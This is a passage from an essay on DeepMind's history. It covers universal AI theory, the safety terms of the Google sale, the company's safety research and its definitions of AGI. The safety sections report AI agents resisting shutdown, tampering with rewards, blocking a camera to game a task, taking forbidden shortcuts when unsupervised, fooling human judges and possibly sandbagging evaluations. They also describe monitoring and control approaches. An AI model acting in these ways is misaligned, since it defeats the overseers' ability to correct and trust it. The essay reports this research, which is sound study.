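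A real network only approximates the ideal predictor. Li and Teng (2026), neither of whom works at DeepMind, analyze the resulting error in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. They measure the gap between a real predictor and the ideal one by the extra bits the real one needs on average over a whole sequence. If this gap is 0.01 bits, the total squared error, averaged over all environments in proportion to their weights, rises by less than 0.01. The guarantee is much weaker for a single environment with a small weight. In an environment with a weight of about one in a million, which corresponds to a description of some 20 bits, the ideal predictor's total error stays below about 14, but Li and Teng can guarantee only that the real predictor's stays below roughly 11,500.

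Li and Teng also prove that the guarantee can't be much better. A predictor could be perfect except after a rare opening, where it guesses at random for thousands of steps. This hardly affects its average performance because the opening is rare, but the predictor fails badly in an environment that always begins that way. This may help explain why a language model can do very well on broad tests and poorly on an unusual task. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs and say that they checked them all.

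The choice of reference machine, the main weakness of Legg's measure, is also a problem here. If researchers train a predictor on programs in one language and test it on programs in another, the same form of guarantee holds, but the approximation error can grow by a factor of 4 for each bit of difference between the two languages. A difference of 10 bits gives a factor of about a million, so a predictor that is nearly universal in one language may be a poor one in another.

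### Agents that predict themselves

The newest extension of AIXI deals with other agents. AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment and assumes that a program can compute that environment. An environment that contains another AIXI breaks this assumption, because no program can run AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces the environment with a universe that includes the agent, which must predict its own actions as well as its observations. The paper uses an idealised device called a reflective oracle, which lets such agents form consistent predictions about one another.

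Predicting itself changes how the agent behaves. Suppose two copies of one program must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and the other scores nothing. The usual argument for defecting is that it gives a higher score whatever the other does. An agent that predicts itself expects its copy to almost certainly make the same choice, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. In the new theory, this reasoning follows from the preference for simplicity, since a universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated agents.

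Of the thirteen authors, only Hutter is affiliated with Google DeepMind. Most of the others belong to a separate Google team called Paradigms of Intelligence, so universal AI theory has a following at Google outside the company that Legg founded. The work is still theoretical, but its authors suggest it as a model for agents built on large predictive networks, which also predict their own actions and observations together.

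### The turn to language models

OpenAI, a rival company, released the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, which showed how much a network could gain from more computing power and text. A reviewer of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis concludes that DeepMind underestimated this effect around 2019 and temporarily fell behind as a result. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence".

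The reviewer's verdict is a single sentence, and the people Mallaby interviewed spoke with hindsight. The paper on scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors fall as its size, data and computing power grow, came out in 2020. So in 2019 DeepMind could have underrated the general idea, but not those published results.

DeepMind did follow fairly soon. It described its language model Gopher in 2021 and Chinchilla in 2022, the latter in a paper on how to make the best use of a fixed budget of computing power. OpenAI released ChatGPT late in 2022, and Google's Gemini models followed in 2023, by which time Hassabis was telling Mallaby "This is wartime". Competition explains the urgency of Gemini better than any theory of intelligence does, but it can't be the whole reason DeepMind took up language models, since it had built two before ChatGPT appeared.

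### Were the theorists right about prediction?

The success of language models arguably vindicates Legg's view that good prediction is the core of general intelligence. A single algorithm trained to predict text learns to translate, write code and solve mathematical problems. Chinchilla could also predict images and speech to some extent. This resembles Legg's 2008 guess about an algorithm that efficiently predicts many kinds of sequence, and neural networks were on his list.

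Language models resemble AIXI less closely in other respects. AIXI predicts the consequences of its own actions, while a language model mostly learns to predict what people have already written. That text contains the results of many experiments, so the model doesn't need the trial and error that the 1,024 buttons require. Language models therefore show what prediction can achieve when people have already done the exploring, which is a weaker claim than Legg's.

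Developers now usually add reinforcement learning after training a model on text, so the result, like AIXI, combines prediction with the pursuit of reward. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that AIXI uses its predictor to look ahead and choose actions, while a typical language-model agent uses its predictor only as the starting point for a policy. The agent then learns from rewards it has already received, without using the predictor to look ahead. Legg could answer that such a policy still predicts implicitly, as he said of all reinforcement learning. If every agent that chooses well counts as predicting, though, any successful agent would confirm his view, and language models would be no special evidence for it.

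The size of these models also doesn't confirm Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must be complex. The theorem concerns predictors that learn every sequence up to some level of complexity, which no language model does. And a model's 140 gigabytes don't measure its complexity in his sense. A short training program and the training data would reproduce the model, so most of its complexity probably comes from what people wrote.

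### Resemblance and influence

The theorists could be right about prediction without having influenced anyone who built a language model. The link between prediction and compression is much older than DeepMind. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on coding, a 1978 method that treats learning as compression, and Matthew Mahoney's 1999 proposal to use text compression as a test of intelligence. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also starts from Shannon, and credits Delétang and colleagues with showing by experiment that language models are general-purpose compressors. Training a network to minimise code length is therefore not evidence that a laboratory's researchers had read Solomonoff.

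Delétang and colleagues used the theory in 2023 to explain what language models such as Chinchilla do, but DeepMind had already described Chinchilla in 2022. In *Learning Universal Predictors* the theory came first. It led the researchers to train networks on the output of random programs, which would make no sense if their aim were a better chatbot. MC-AIXI's designers also started from the equation, but they weren't at DeepMind. The clear cases of influence at the company are therefore research papers, not its language models.

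The theory could have led DeepMind to language models early. In 2006 Hutter set up a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia, because he held that compressing human knowledge well requires intelligence. The extract was the first 100 million bytes of the text on which Delétang and colleagues later tested Chinchilla. Anyone who took Hutter's reasoning seriously had a reason to train the largest possible predictor of text well before OpenAI did. One of DeepMind's founders was a former student of Hutter's, but the company put its effort into games.

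That is the strongest evidence against the idea that universal AI theory guided the company's strategy. It isn't conclusive, because the theory gives no reason to expect that a neural network would keep improving as it grew, and until about 2019 almost nobody outside OpenAI was betting heavily on that. The case would be weaker if a memo from before then showed Legg using Solomonoff's theory to argue for large text predictors, or if there were evidence that he pressed for Gopher on those grounds.

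## Safety terms and safety research that followed from the founders' concern

Before DeepMind existed, Legg thought that AI might wipe out humanity if it was built badly, and that careful people should build it anyway. If the founders meant this, it should have affected how they ran the company. They did try to limit what a buyer could do with their technology, and DeepMind's researchers studied how an agent that maximises reward can go wrong. DeepMind published that research, so anyone can check it, but the limits on the buyer are much harder to establish because neither DeepMind nor Google has released the contract.

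### The terms of the sale to Google

Safety was a formal condition of DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer. The terms barred Google from using the technology for weapons and required an independent committee to oversee the deployment of AGI. Mallaby's account relies mainly on what people told him.

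*DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article by Hodson, describes an oversight body called the Ethics Board. A person familiar with the deal told him that both sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted, in the year before the sale. The agreement put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist, under the board's control. Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board. Hodson doesn't quote the agreement, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it.

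Both accounts describe an oversight condition, though both could come from the same few people. They differ on how strong it was. A committee that oversees deployment might only be able to object to a release, while a board that controls the technology could keep Google from using it. Neither body would have had much to do until someone decided that AGI existed, and neither account explains who would decide or by what test.

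Hassabis was in a good position to bargain. According to Hodson, he had plenty of cash and planned to fund research by designing games, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating. Founders who cared only about price would have had little reason to use their bargaining power to get an ethics board. But the board also protected DeepMind's independence, which Hassabis wanted anyway, so the terms don't show how much he feared AGI.

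### What became of independent oversight

Nobody has reported more than one meeting of the board. Walter Isaacson evidently describes that meeting in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind. Hassabis and Google co-founder Larry Page attended it in 2015 at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk's chief of staff recalled that Musk came away thinking the board was worthless, because Google's leaders had no intention of limiting their own power. By the end of the year Musk had helped found OpenAI, so one of DeepMind's safety advisers was backing a competitor.

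The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, citing people familiar with the talks, that the founders had also spent years asking Google for more autonomy for DeepMind. One idea was a legal structure like those non-profit groups use, because the founders thought a single company shouldn't control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year and left ethical oversight of DeepMind's work to a board made up mostly of senior Google executives.

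By then the founders had less bargaining power. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, and the £54 million it billed to other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, covered about a quarter of its staff costs. Hodson describes Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, as a sympathiser. Page stepped down at the end of 2019.

DeepMind's health division was a smaller test of outside oversight for the founders. Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel for it in 2016 because its work needed confidential patient records. Panel member Mike Bracken left in December 2017. According to several people who spoke to Hodson, he thought the panel was mostly window-dressing, and Suleyman had scoffed at his request for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's head, Julian Huppert, argued that its members' freedom to speak openly made it more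 radical than Bracken expected. In November 2018 DeepMind announced the division would move into Google. Hospitals' replies to freedom of information requests show that DeepMind gave them three days' notice.

The restriction on weapons has also weakened. Google's published AI principles ruled out weapons from 2018 until February 2025, when the company removed the commitment. Hassabis co-wrote the blog post introducing the change. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a July 2026 post by the blogger thezvi, discusses the resignation of Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher. Turner said he had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. According to TBPN Digest, Mallaby accepts that Hassabis has not fully kept the military commitment.

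Hassabis reportedly told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward, because a race that now includes China makes it hard for any one company to slow down. This comes from TBPN Digest's paraphrase of Mallaby's recollection, so the wording may not be Hassabis's. The admission is still believable because it reflects poorly on him.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
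| The sale barred weapons and required independent oversight of AGI | Mallaby's interviews |
| A signed agreement gave an Ethics Board control of AGI technology | Hodson's unnamed source |
| The board met in 2015 | Recollections in Isaacson's biography |
| Google ended the talks on autonomy in 2021 | Unnamed sources in a newspaper |
| Hospitals had three days' notice of the move to Google | Documents the hospitals released |
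| Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025 | Google's published principles |
| Hassabis thinks he is failing as a steward | Mallaby's interviews, in paraphrase |

### Why the ideal agent is a useful test case

While the founders were losing the argument over who would control DeepMind, its researchers were studying ways to keep machines under human control. Legg had hoped in his thesis that others would use AIXI to study safety. AIXI is useful for this because it already learns and plans as well as its theory allows, so anything dangerous it would do must result from its goal or set-up, and a better algorithm would not prevent it.

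In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a point whenever its camera shows a clean floor. With a delusion box, it could stop cleaning and make the camera always show a clean floor. Ring and Orseau argued that an ideal reward-seeker would use the box and then care mainly about surviving to keep using it. An agent that sought knowledge would leave the box alone, because faked observations teach it nothing. Orseau later joined DeepMind.

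### Interruptions

Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, of the University of Oxford, asked in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) whether an agent would learn to avoid being switched off. Their example is a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying boxes in matters more, so the robot gets a larger reward for it. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside.

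Suppose carrying earns 10 points and sorting earns 6. With the interruptions, carrying earns only 5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort, even on dry days. The operator only wanted to protect the robot from the rain but has accidentally changed its goal. A more capable robot might learn to disable the switch.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari agent, already has this property. Q-learning rates an action by the best thing the agent could do next, whatever the operator then makes it do. A related method, Sarsa, rates an action by what the agent actually does next, so forced actions distort its estimates, but a small change fixes this. They also showed how to make an ideal, uncomputable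 agent safely interruptible in any computable environment that doesn't involve chance.

These proofs cover what an agent learns in the long run, so an agent could still resist while it is learning. The agent is also indifferent to the switch rather than cooperative, so it has no reason to break the switch on purpose but also no reason to avoid breaking it by accident.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a safety organisation, found that some language models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down before they had finished a task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at DeepMind investigated and found that the models complied when told clearly that shutting down took priority over the task. In that experiment, at least, unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a wish to survive. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, still expects such a wish to arise. According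 to TBPN Digest, he told Mallaby that anyone who instructs an AI to defend itself against cyberattack has given it a survival instinct.

### Tampering with the reward

Tom Everitt, who took his doctorate under Hutter and later joined DeepMind, studied agents whose reward signal is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), he, Hutter, Legg, Orseau and Victoria Krakovna distinguish the reward an agent observes from the true reward its designers had in mind. Suppose an agent can settle in any of four rooms, where it observes rewards of 5, 6, 7 and 100. The sensor in the last room is broken, and the true reward there is 0. An ordinary agent settles in that room because it observes the highest reward there.

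More practice doesn't help, because the agent would see the same numbers if the last room really were worth 100. Everitt and his colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no agent can overcome this problem. They found two partial remedies. The agent can use evidence about a room that doesn't depend on the broken sensor, such as reports from elsewhere, or it can stop maximising and choose at random among all the rooms that look good enough. If it picks each of the four with equal probability, it earns an average true reward of 4.5 instead of 0.

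In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt and Hutter, with Ramana Kumar and Krakovna, went further and let the agent change the rule that calculates its reward. In their example, an agent earns a point for each diamond it brings to a goal area and loses one for each rock, but it can also reach a switch that makes each rock earn a point instead. With 2 diamonds and 10 rocks available, the agent can earn at most 2 points without the switch and 12 with it, so an agent that foresees this flips the switch first.

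Their remedy is to make the agent judge its plans by its current reward rule. If it flipped the switch, it would go on to collect rocks, and 2 diamonds and 10 rocks are worth −8 under the current rule, so it leaves the switch alone. But such an agent may also stop its designers from correcting a bad rule, because the correction would change what it does later. Everitt and his colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as if its rule will never change, which gives it no reason to protect or alter the rule. This is close to the indifference to the off switch that Orseau and Armstrong wanted.

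Researchers have since found small versions of this problem in trained systems. In *MONA* (2025), Sebastian Farquhar and others at DeepMind describe an agent that earns a reward for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and the task ends when a camera detects one going in. An agent trained in the usual way learns to block the camera with one box and then push in the others. Farquhar and his colleagues trained another agent to consider only the immediate result of each step and a supervisor's opinion of whether the step was sensible. That agent gains nothing from blocking the camera, since the benefit would come later. However, it can plan only as far ahead as its supervisor.

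This line of research owes more to universal AI than any of DeepMind's other published safety work. Its researchers included Legg, his former supervisor Marcus Hutter, and another of Hutter's students. They began with the weakness Legg had admitted in his thesis, that an agent might take control of its own reward.

### Gridworlds

Proofs about ideal agents don't show what a real program will do. Legg and seven colleagues, including Jan Leike, Everitt and Orseau, built eight small test environments for *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Each is a grid of squares, like a simple video game. The agent sees its reward, but a second score, hidden from the agent, records whether it behaved as the researchers wanted.

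In one environment, the agent has to reach a goal and can take a forbidden shortcut. A supervisor is present in about half the rounds and punishes the shortcut. The hidden score penalizes the shortcut whether or not the supervisor is present. The researchers tested two modern learning programs, one of them descended from the Atari agent, and both learned to use the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Neither program solved the eight problems satisfactorily.

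The researchers recognised that the test could be called unfair, because the agent never learns that the shortcut is wrong when the supervisor is away. Their result shows less about the two programs than about the rewards, which left out part of what the designers wanted. Designers of real systems will often leave something out too.

In another of the environments, the agent has to move a box out of its way and can push it into a corner, where nobody can get it out again. Turner, before he joined DeepMind, later proposed penalising an agent for any action that changes how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Pushing the box into the corner rules out every goal that needs the box elsewhere, so the agent pushes it another way. The method worked in small grids but is harder to apply in the real world, where almost any useful action affects somebody's options.

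### Learning the goal from people

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) proposed that when designers can't write down everything they want, an agent might learn it from their judgements. The paper was by Paul Christiano, Leike, Legg, Dario Amodei and two others, some of whom worked at DeepMind and some at OpenAI.

A person watches two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to assign rewards that would explain the person's choices, and the agent trains on those rewards. If the network gives one clip a total reward of 2 and the other 1, the predicted probability that the person will prefer the first is e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%. If the person picks the second clip, the network's rewards are adjusted to make that choice more likely.

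A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward, using about 900 human comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time. On Atari games, learning from human comparisons usually did worse than training on the real score. It did better on the racing game Enduro because people rewarded the agent for getting close to passing another car, which gave it more feedback than the score, which rose only when it passed one.

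In his article, Hodson worried that involving people in training would lose the speed of automating it. The 2017 results had partly answered this, since people judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour and the network scored the rest. Relying on the network has drawbacks, however. One simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to the judges to be holding the object. Researchers have since found the same weakness in language models, which can learn to flatter people or sound convincing because judges like it. The more a developer trains a model against such a network, the further the network's scores can drift from the judgments of the people it imitates.

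### Judging work that people can't check alone

A second weakness is that people can only reward what they can judge. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Legg, Everitt and three colleagues suggest training AI assistants to help people judge. For example, someone training an agent to write fantasy novels would take far too long to read every draft, so they first train simpler agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar or follow a character's development. The person judges the novel with this help, and the same approach can train the assistants themselves.

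This was a research plan that reported no experiments. Its success depends on whether judging each part is easier than doing the whole task, and whether the assistants' errors stay small as one set trains the next. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at DeepMind tested a related idea, in which two strong language models debate a question before a weaker model that acts as judge. Debate helped the judge when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't. On other questions, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

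### From ideal agents to a plan for AGI

In April 2025 DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, whose thirty authors include Legg, Everitt, Krakovna and Turner. They consider it plausible that AGI will arrive by 2030 and want safeguards that a company can add quickly to the models it already trains. They list four kinds of risk: people misusing an AI, an AI knowingly acting against its developers' wishes (misalignment), an AI making honest mistakes, and harm from the way many people and systems interact. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment.

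DeepMind researchers propose two defences against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, with AI systems helping people judge its work, much as Leike and Legg proposed in 2018. The second, in case that training has failed, is for the company to treat the model like an employee it doesn't fully trust, restricting its access and monitoring what it does.

The second defence draws little on universal AI, and it could work for a machine whose goals nobody understands. It also suits language models, which have no single explicit reward to analyse mathematically. The 2025 paper describes research that still needs doing, so the last line of Legg's 2009 Halloween slide seems to have been right.

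### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework sets critical capability levels, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm without added safeguards. Google tests its models against these levels during development. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports stronger security requirements and new "tracked" tiers. These tiers sit below the red lines for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they should give earlier warning.

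Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on its newest model, applies both kinds of level. It also covers testing by outside organisations, and whether the model can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. The gridworld agents that behaved well only under supervision were an earlier, simpler example of that problem. Google withheld Argon from the public at its launch on 30 September and gave only restricted access, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is better evidence of restraint than the framework, because a company that holds back a flagship model loses customers.

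But Google writes the levels and decides what to do when a model reaches one, and no outside body can overrule it. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, were to leave DeepMind from September 2026 for the Google division that handles public policy and relations with governments. The move could make the testers more independent by separating them from the people who build the model. It could also make them less independent, because their new division represents Google's interests to governments.

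### The DeepMind Institute

On 16 September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and its effects on society. According to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), Legg is its managing editor and directs it with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Their launch essay names cybersecurity and biological threats as present concerns, and the loss of control over self-improving systems as a future one. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes the institute as a forum for outside researchers as well as Google's own.

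In one of the first essays, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of DeepMind want developers to preserve a safeguard particular to language models. These models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check it for signs of deception. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model. If so, much of the earlier safety research covers only part of the problem, because it studied a single agent with a single reward.

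At the launch, Legg told the Financial Times that AI capabilities must not advance faster than the controls on them, according to CNA. He also called Amodei's proposal to slow releases without pausing them "interesting directionally". Legg, who had ranked AI as the century's greatest risk 15 years earlier, was endorsing the proposal cautiously. He didn't commit Google to anything, and the DeepMind Institute states that its essays aren't Google's official view.

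Hassabis has made a more definite proposal in an essay that the Institute republished. He wants a standards body within the US government, modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers, to test the most advanced models before and after release. Nate Soares, who heads the since-renamed Singularity Institute, objected that Hassabis has no plan for what to do if a test shows that a model is dangerous. The objection is serious, because if tests had no consequences, each company would decide for itself what to do, as Google does now.

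### Safety and competition

DeepMind's research is the strongest evidence that concern for safety shaped the company. Legg co-authored papers on how agents go wrong for about eight years, even though the company had strong commercial reasons to work on something else. The terms of DeepMind's sale and its long attempt to win autonomy also support this view. Google's decision to hold back its chatbots in 2022 is weak evidence, because TBPN Digest reports that Google was worried about its reputation for reliable information.

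Hassabis's own verdict, the weakened commitment on weapons and the rush to build Gemini after OpenAI released ChatGPT all support the view that competition overrode this concern. But competition can't explain everything that went wrong, because Google ended the talks on autonomy in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The founders lost the argument over autonomy because they had sold the company, and competition later made that loss matter more.

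The safety research may also have helped to start the race. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a version of the method that Christiano, Legg and Amodei had published in 2017, and learning from people's preferences made its language models much more pleasant to use. Legg's early case for building AI depended on the gain in safety exceeding any acceleration of AI development. This research contributed to both, and nobody has measured which effect was larger.

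In 2009 Legg expected that once a team made serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design safe. ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) reports that Hassabis now feels AGI is "close at hand", so by Legg's plan everyone should now be concentrating on safety. But neither founder is now in charge of the models. Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum* reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who led the work on the Atari agent, took over Gemini's development in August 2026 and answers directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

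## What DeepMind means by artificial general intelligence now

Whether AGI is close, as Hassabis feels it is, depends on what counts as AGI. Legg first proposed the term as a name for a field of research, when most AI programs did a single job. In the Google DeepMind podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he told Hannah Fry that people online soon began asking when AGI would arrive. By then the term meant a kind of machine, which needed a definition, and he said that not writing one was perhaps a mistake.

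In 2008 Legg defined intelligence with a formula for an agent's average reward over all computable environments. But since 2023 he and his colleagues have defined AGI by comparing machines with people.

### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), eight Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, review nine definitions of AGI before proposing their own. They reject the Turing test because it often shows only how easy people are to fool, and they reject consciousness as a criterion because scientists don't agree on how to detect it. Suleyman had suggested testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million in several months. The researchers like the idea of a complex task that people value, but they find this one too narrow and warn that an AI aiming only at profit could be a safety risk.

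"Levels of AGI" attributes to Legg the definition of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. It cites his thesis, but the definition Legg argues for there covers all computable environments. That broader definition isn't among the nine the paper reviews.

Morris and colleagues think any definition of AGI should follow six principles:

1. Judge what a system can do, and ignore how it does it. An AGI needn't think like a human or be conscious.
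2. Judge both the range of tasks and how well the system does them.
3. Count cognitive tasks but don't require physical ones. Include "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
4. Judge what the system could do, even if nobody has put it to use. Otherwise legal and social obstacles would affect the verdict.
5. Choose realistic tasks that people value, including for artistic or social reasons.
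6. Describe the stages on the way to AGI as well as the end, as engineers do with the standard levels of self-driving cars.

The first principle agrees with Legg's 2008 argument that understanding matters only if it affects performance. But the fifth principle clearly departs from his formula, which counts an environment whether or not anyone cares about it.

The levels form a grid, with performance on one side and generality on the other.

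| Level | Minimum performance on most tasks | Narrow systems | General systems (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | Median of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
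| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish | None (superintelligence) |

A program is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so one that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in it. The language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding, but their weaker mathematics and factual accuracy kept them at Emerging overall. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI comes closest to what most earlier writers, including Legg, meant by AGI.

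"Levels of AGI" does not provide a test for AGI. It leaves open which tasks a test should include and how many a system must pass, though it suggests the share would be very high and probably below 100%. It calls for a benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks.

The grid also has only two columns, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five levels of generality based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. Their criticism is fair, because AlphaZero, which plays three games, shares a cell with Stockfish, which plays one. Legg's 2008 formula avoided this problem because every additional environment an agent masters raises its score.

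### Legg's three stages

In the interview with Fry, Legg described his own three-stage scale. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He chose this bar because a system below it would still fail at things we expect of people, while a much higher bar would exclude many people.

Legg would test for minimal AGI in two phases. The first is a collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which the testers know how people typically perform. A system that fails any of them isn't AGI. If it passes them all, the second phase begins, and a team gets a month or more to look inside the system and search for any typical human ability it lacks. If they can't find one after a few months, Legg would accept for practical purposes that the system is AGI.

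Minimal AGI is a stricter standard than Competent AGI in the 2023 grid because it covers all tasks rather than most, but a looser one because the system only has to match typical people rather than the median skilled adult.

Legg thought the systems of December 2025 fell short. They could speak about 150 languages and knew about the suburb where he grew up, but they were poor at continual learning, which means picking up new skills over a long period, as a person does in a new job. They also had trouble reasoning about pictures. For example, a system asked which of two cars was bigger might not allow for one looking smaller because it was further away. Legg saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing these faults.

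Full AGI can achieve everything human minds have achieved, such as new theories in physics or great symphonies. Legg distinguishes it from a machine that does what typical people do, because such a machine may still lack something that Mozart or Einstein had.

Artificial superintelligence goes far beyond human ability. Legg's reason for expecting it is still hardware, as it was in his thesis, and he now compares the brain's 20 watts with a data centre's 200 megawatts. But he told Fry that he had tried several times to define superintelligence and that every attempt had significant problems.

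### Cognitive profiles

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), with Legg as the last author. The paper divides human cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. The plan is to test a system on each faculty with tasks the system hasn't seen before, and have independent auditors check the results.

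Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of these people it outperforms. For example, a system might beat 98% of them at reasoning and 20% at learning. The result is a profile with ten scores and no overall score.

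Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but it doesn't mean the system matches half the people on all ten at once. If the faculties were unrelated, a person would have a 1 in 2 chance of being below the median on each, so only 1 in 1,024 people would be below it on all ten. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share is larger, but the system would still be more consistent across the faculties than many of the people it was compared with.

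Learning is one of ten faculties here, and learning from reward is one of six kinds of learning. Another is learning by watching people perform a skill. In Legg's 2008 framework, reward was the only way to give an agent a goal.

So far this is a plan. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for imaginary systems, and they say good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In the company's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outsiders to help build the missing tests in a public competition.

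### "The human brain" and Hassabis's test

In April 2025 Google (2025) defined AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The DeepMind Institute's launch essay of September 2026, which Legg, Hassabis and Manyika signed, instead defines it as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin. A system with a few cognitive weaknesses could therefore meet the first definition but not the second.

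The phrase "the human brain" is also ambiguous. If it means a typical brain, the Institute's definition is close to Legg's minimal AGI. If it includes everything that any brain has ever done, the definition is close to full AGI.

Hassabis prefers the more demanding interpretation of AGI. Observer (2026) reported that at a summit in New Delhi that February, he complained of "jagged intelligence", since DeepMind's model had performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet such models still made mistakes in elementary mathematics. He wanted future systems to be consistent, to plan over long periods and to keep learning after release, because current models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world". He would recognise AGI by its "true creativity", which in science means posing the right questions and hypotheses as well as solving problems set by others.

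*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of definitions, similarly requires a system to adapt at least as generally as a human scientist. Most people would fail both tests. Hassabis's test is also hard to apply, because judges have to decide whether a new idea is good. Burnell and colleagues left creativity out of their ten faculties partly for this reason.

Hassabis expected AGI in five to eight years, between 2031 and 2034. Legg's dates for full AGI in The Decoder cover the same four years. The two founders seem to largely agree on when such machines will arrive but disagree about which milestone should be called AGI.

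### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Tasks that count | Weights | Top of the scale | Learning or finished skill | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal measure (2008) | Every computable environment | Halved for each extra bit of description | AIXI's score | Both, since slow learning loses reward | Essential |
| Levels of AGI (2023) | Non-physical tasks people value | None given; a system must reach the level on most tasks | Better than every human | Mostly skill; learning is one of the tasks | Not needed |
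| Minimal AGI (2025) | What people can typically do | None; a single failure decides | A pass mark | Mostly skill; includes continual learning | Not needed |
| Full AGI (2025) | Everything human minds can do | None; any gap decides | The limit of human thought | Mostly skill; includes continual learning | Not needed |
| Cognitive profile (2026) | Ten human faculties | A separate score for each | Better than everyone in the sample | Learning is one of the ten | One of six kinds of learning |
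| DeepMind Institute (2026) | All capabilities of the human brain | None; any gap decides | The human brain | Not specified | Not needed |
| Hassabis (2026) | Broad, with stress on planning and original science | None; uneven ability disqualifies | A pass mark | Learning must continue after release | Not needed |

In Legg's formula, a strong result in one environment can make up for a weak one in another. Minimal AGI and the Institute's definition don't allow this, because both depend on what the system does worst.

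### Four test cases

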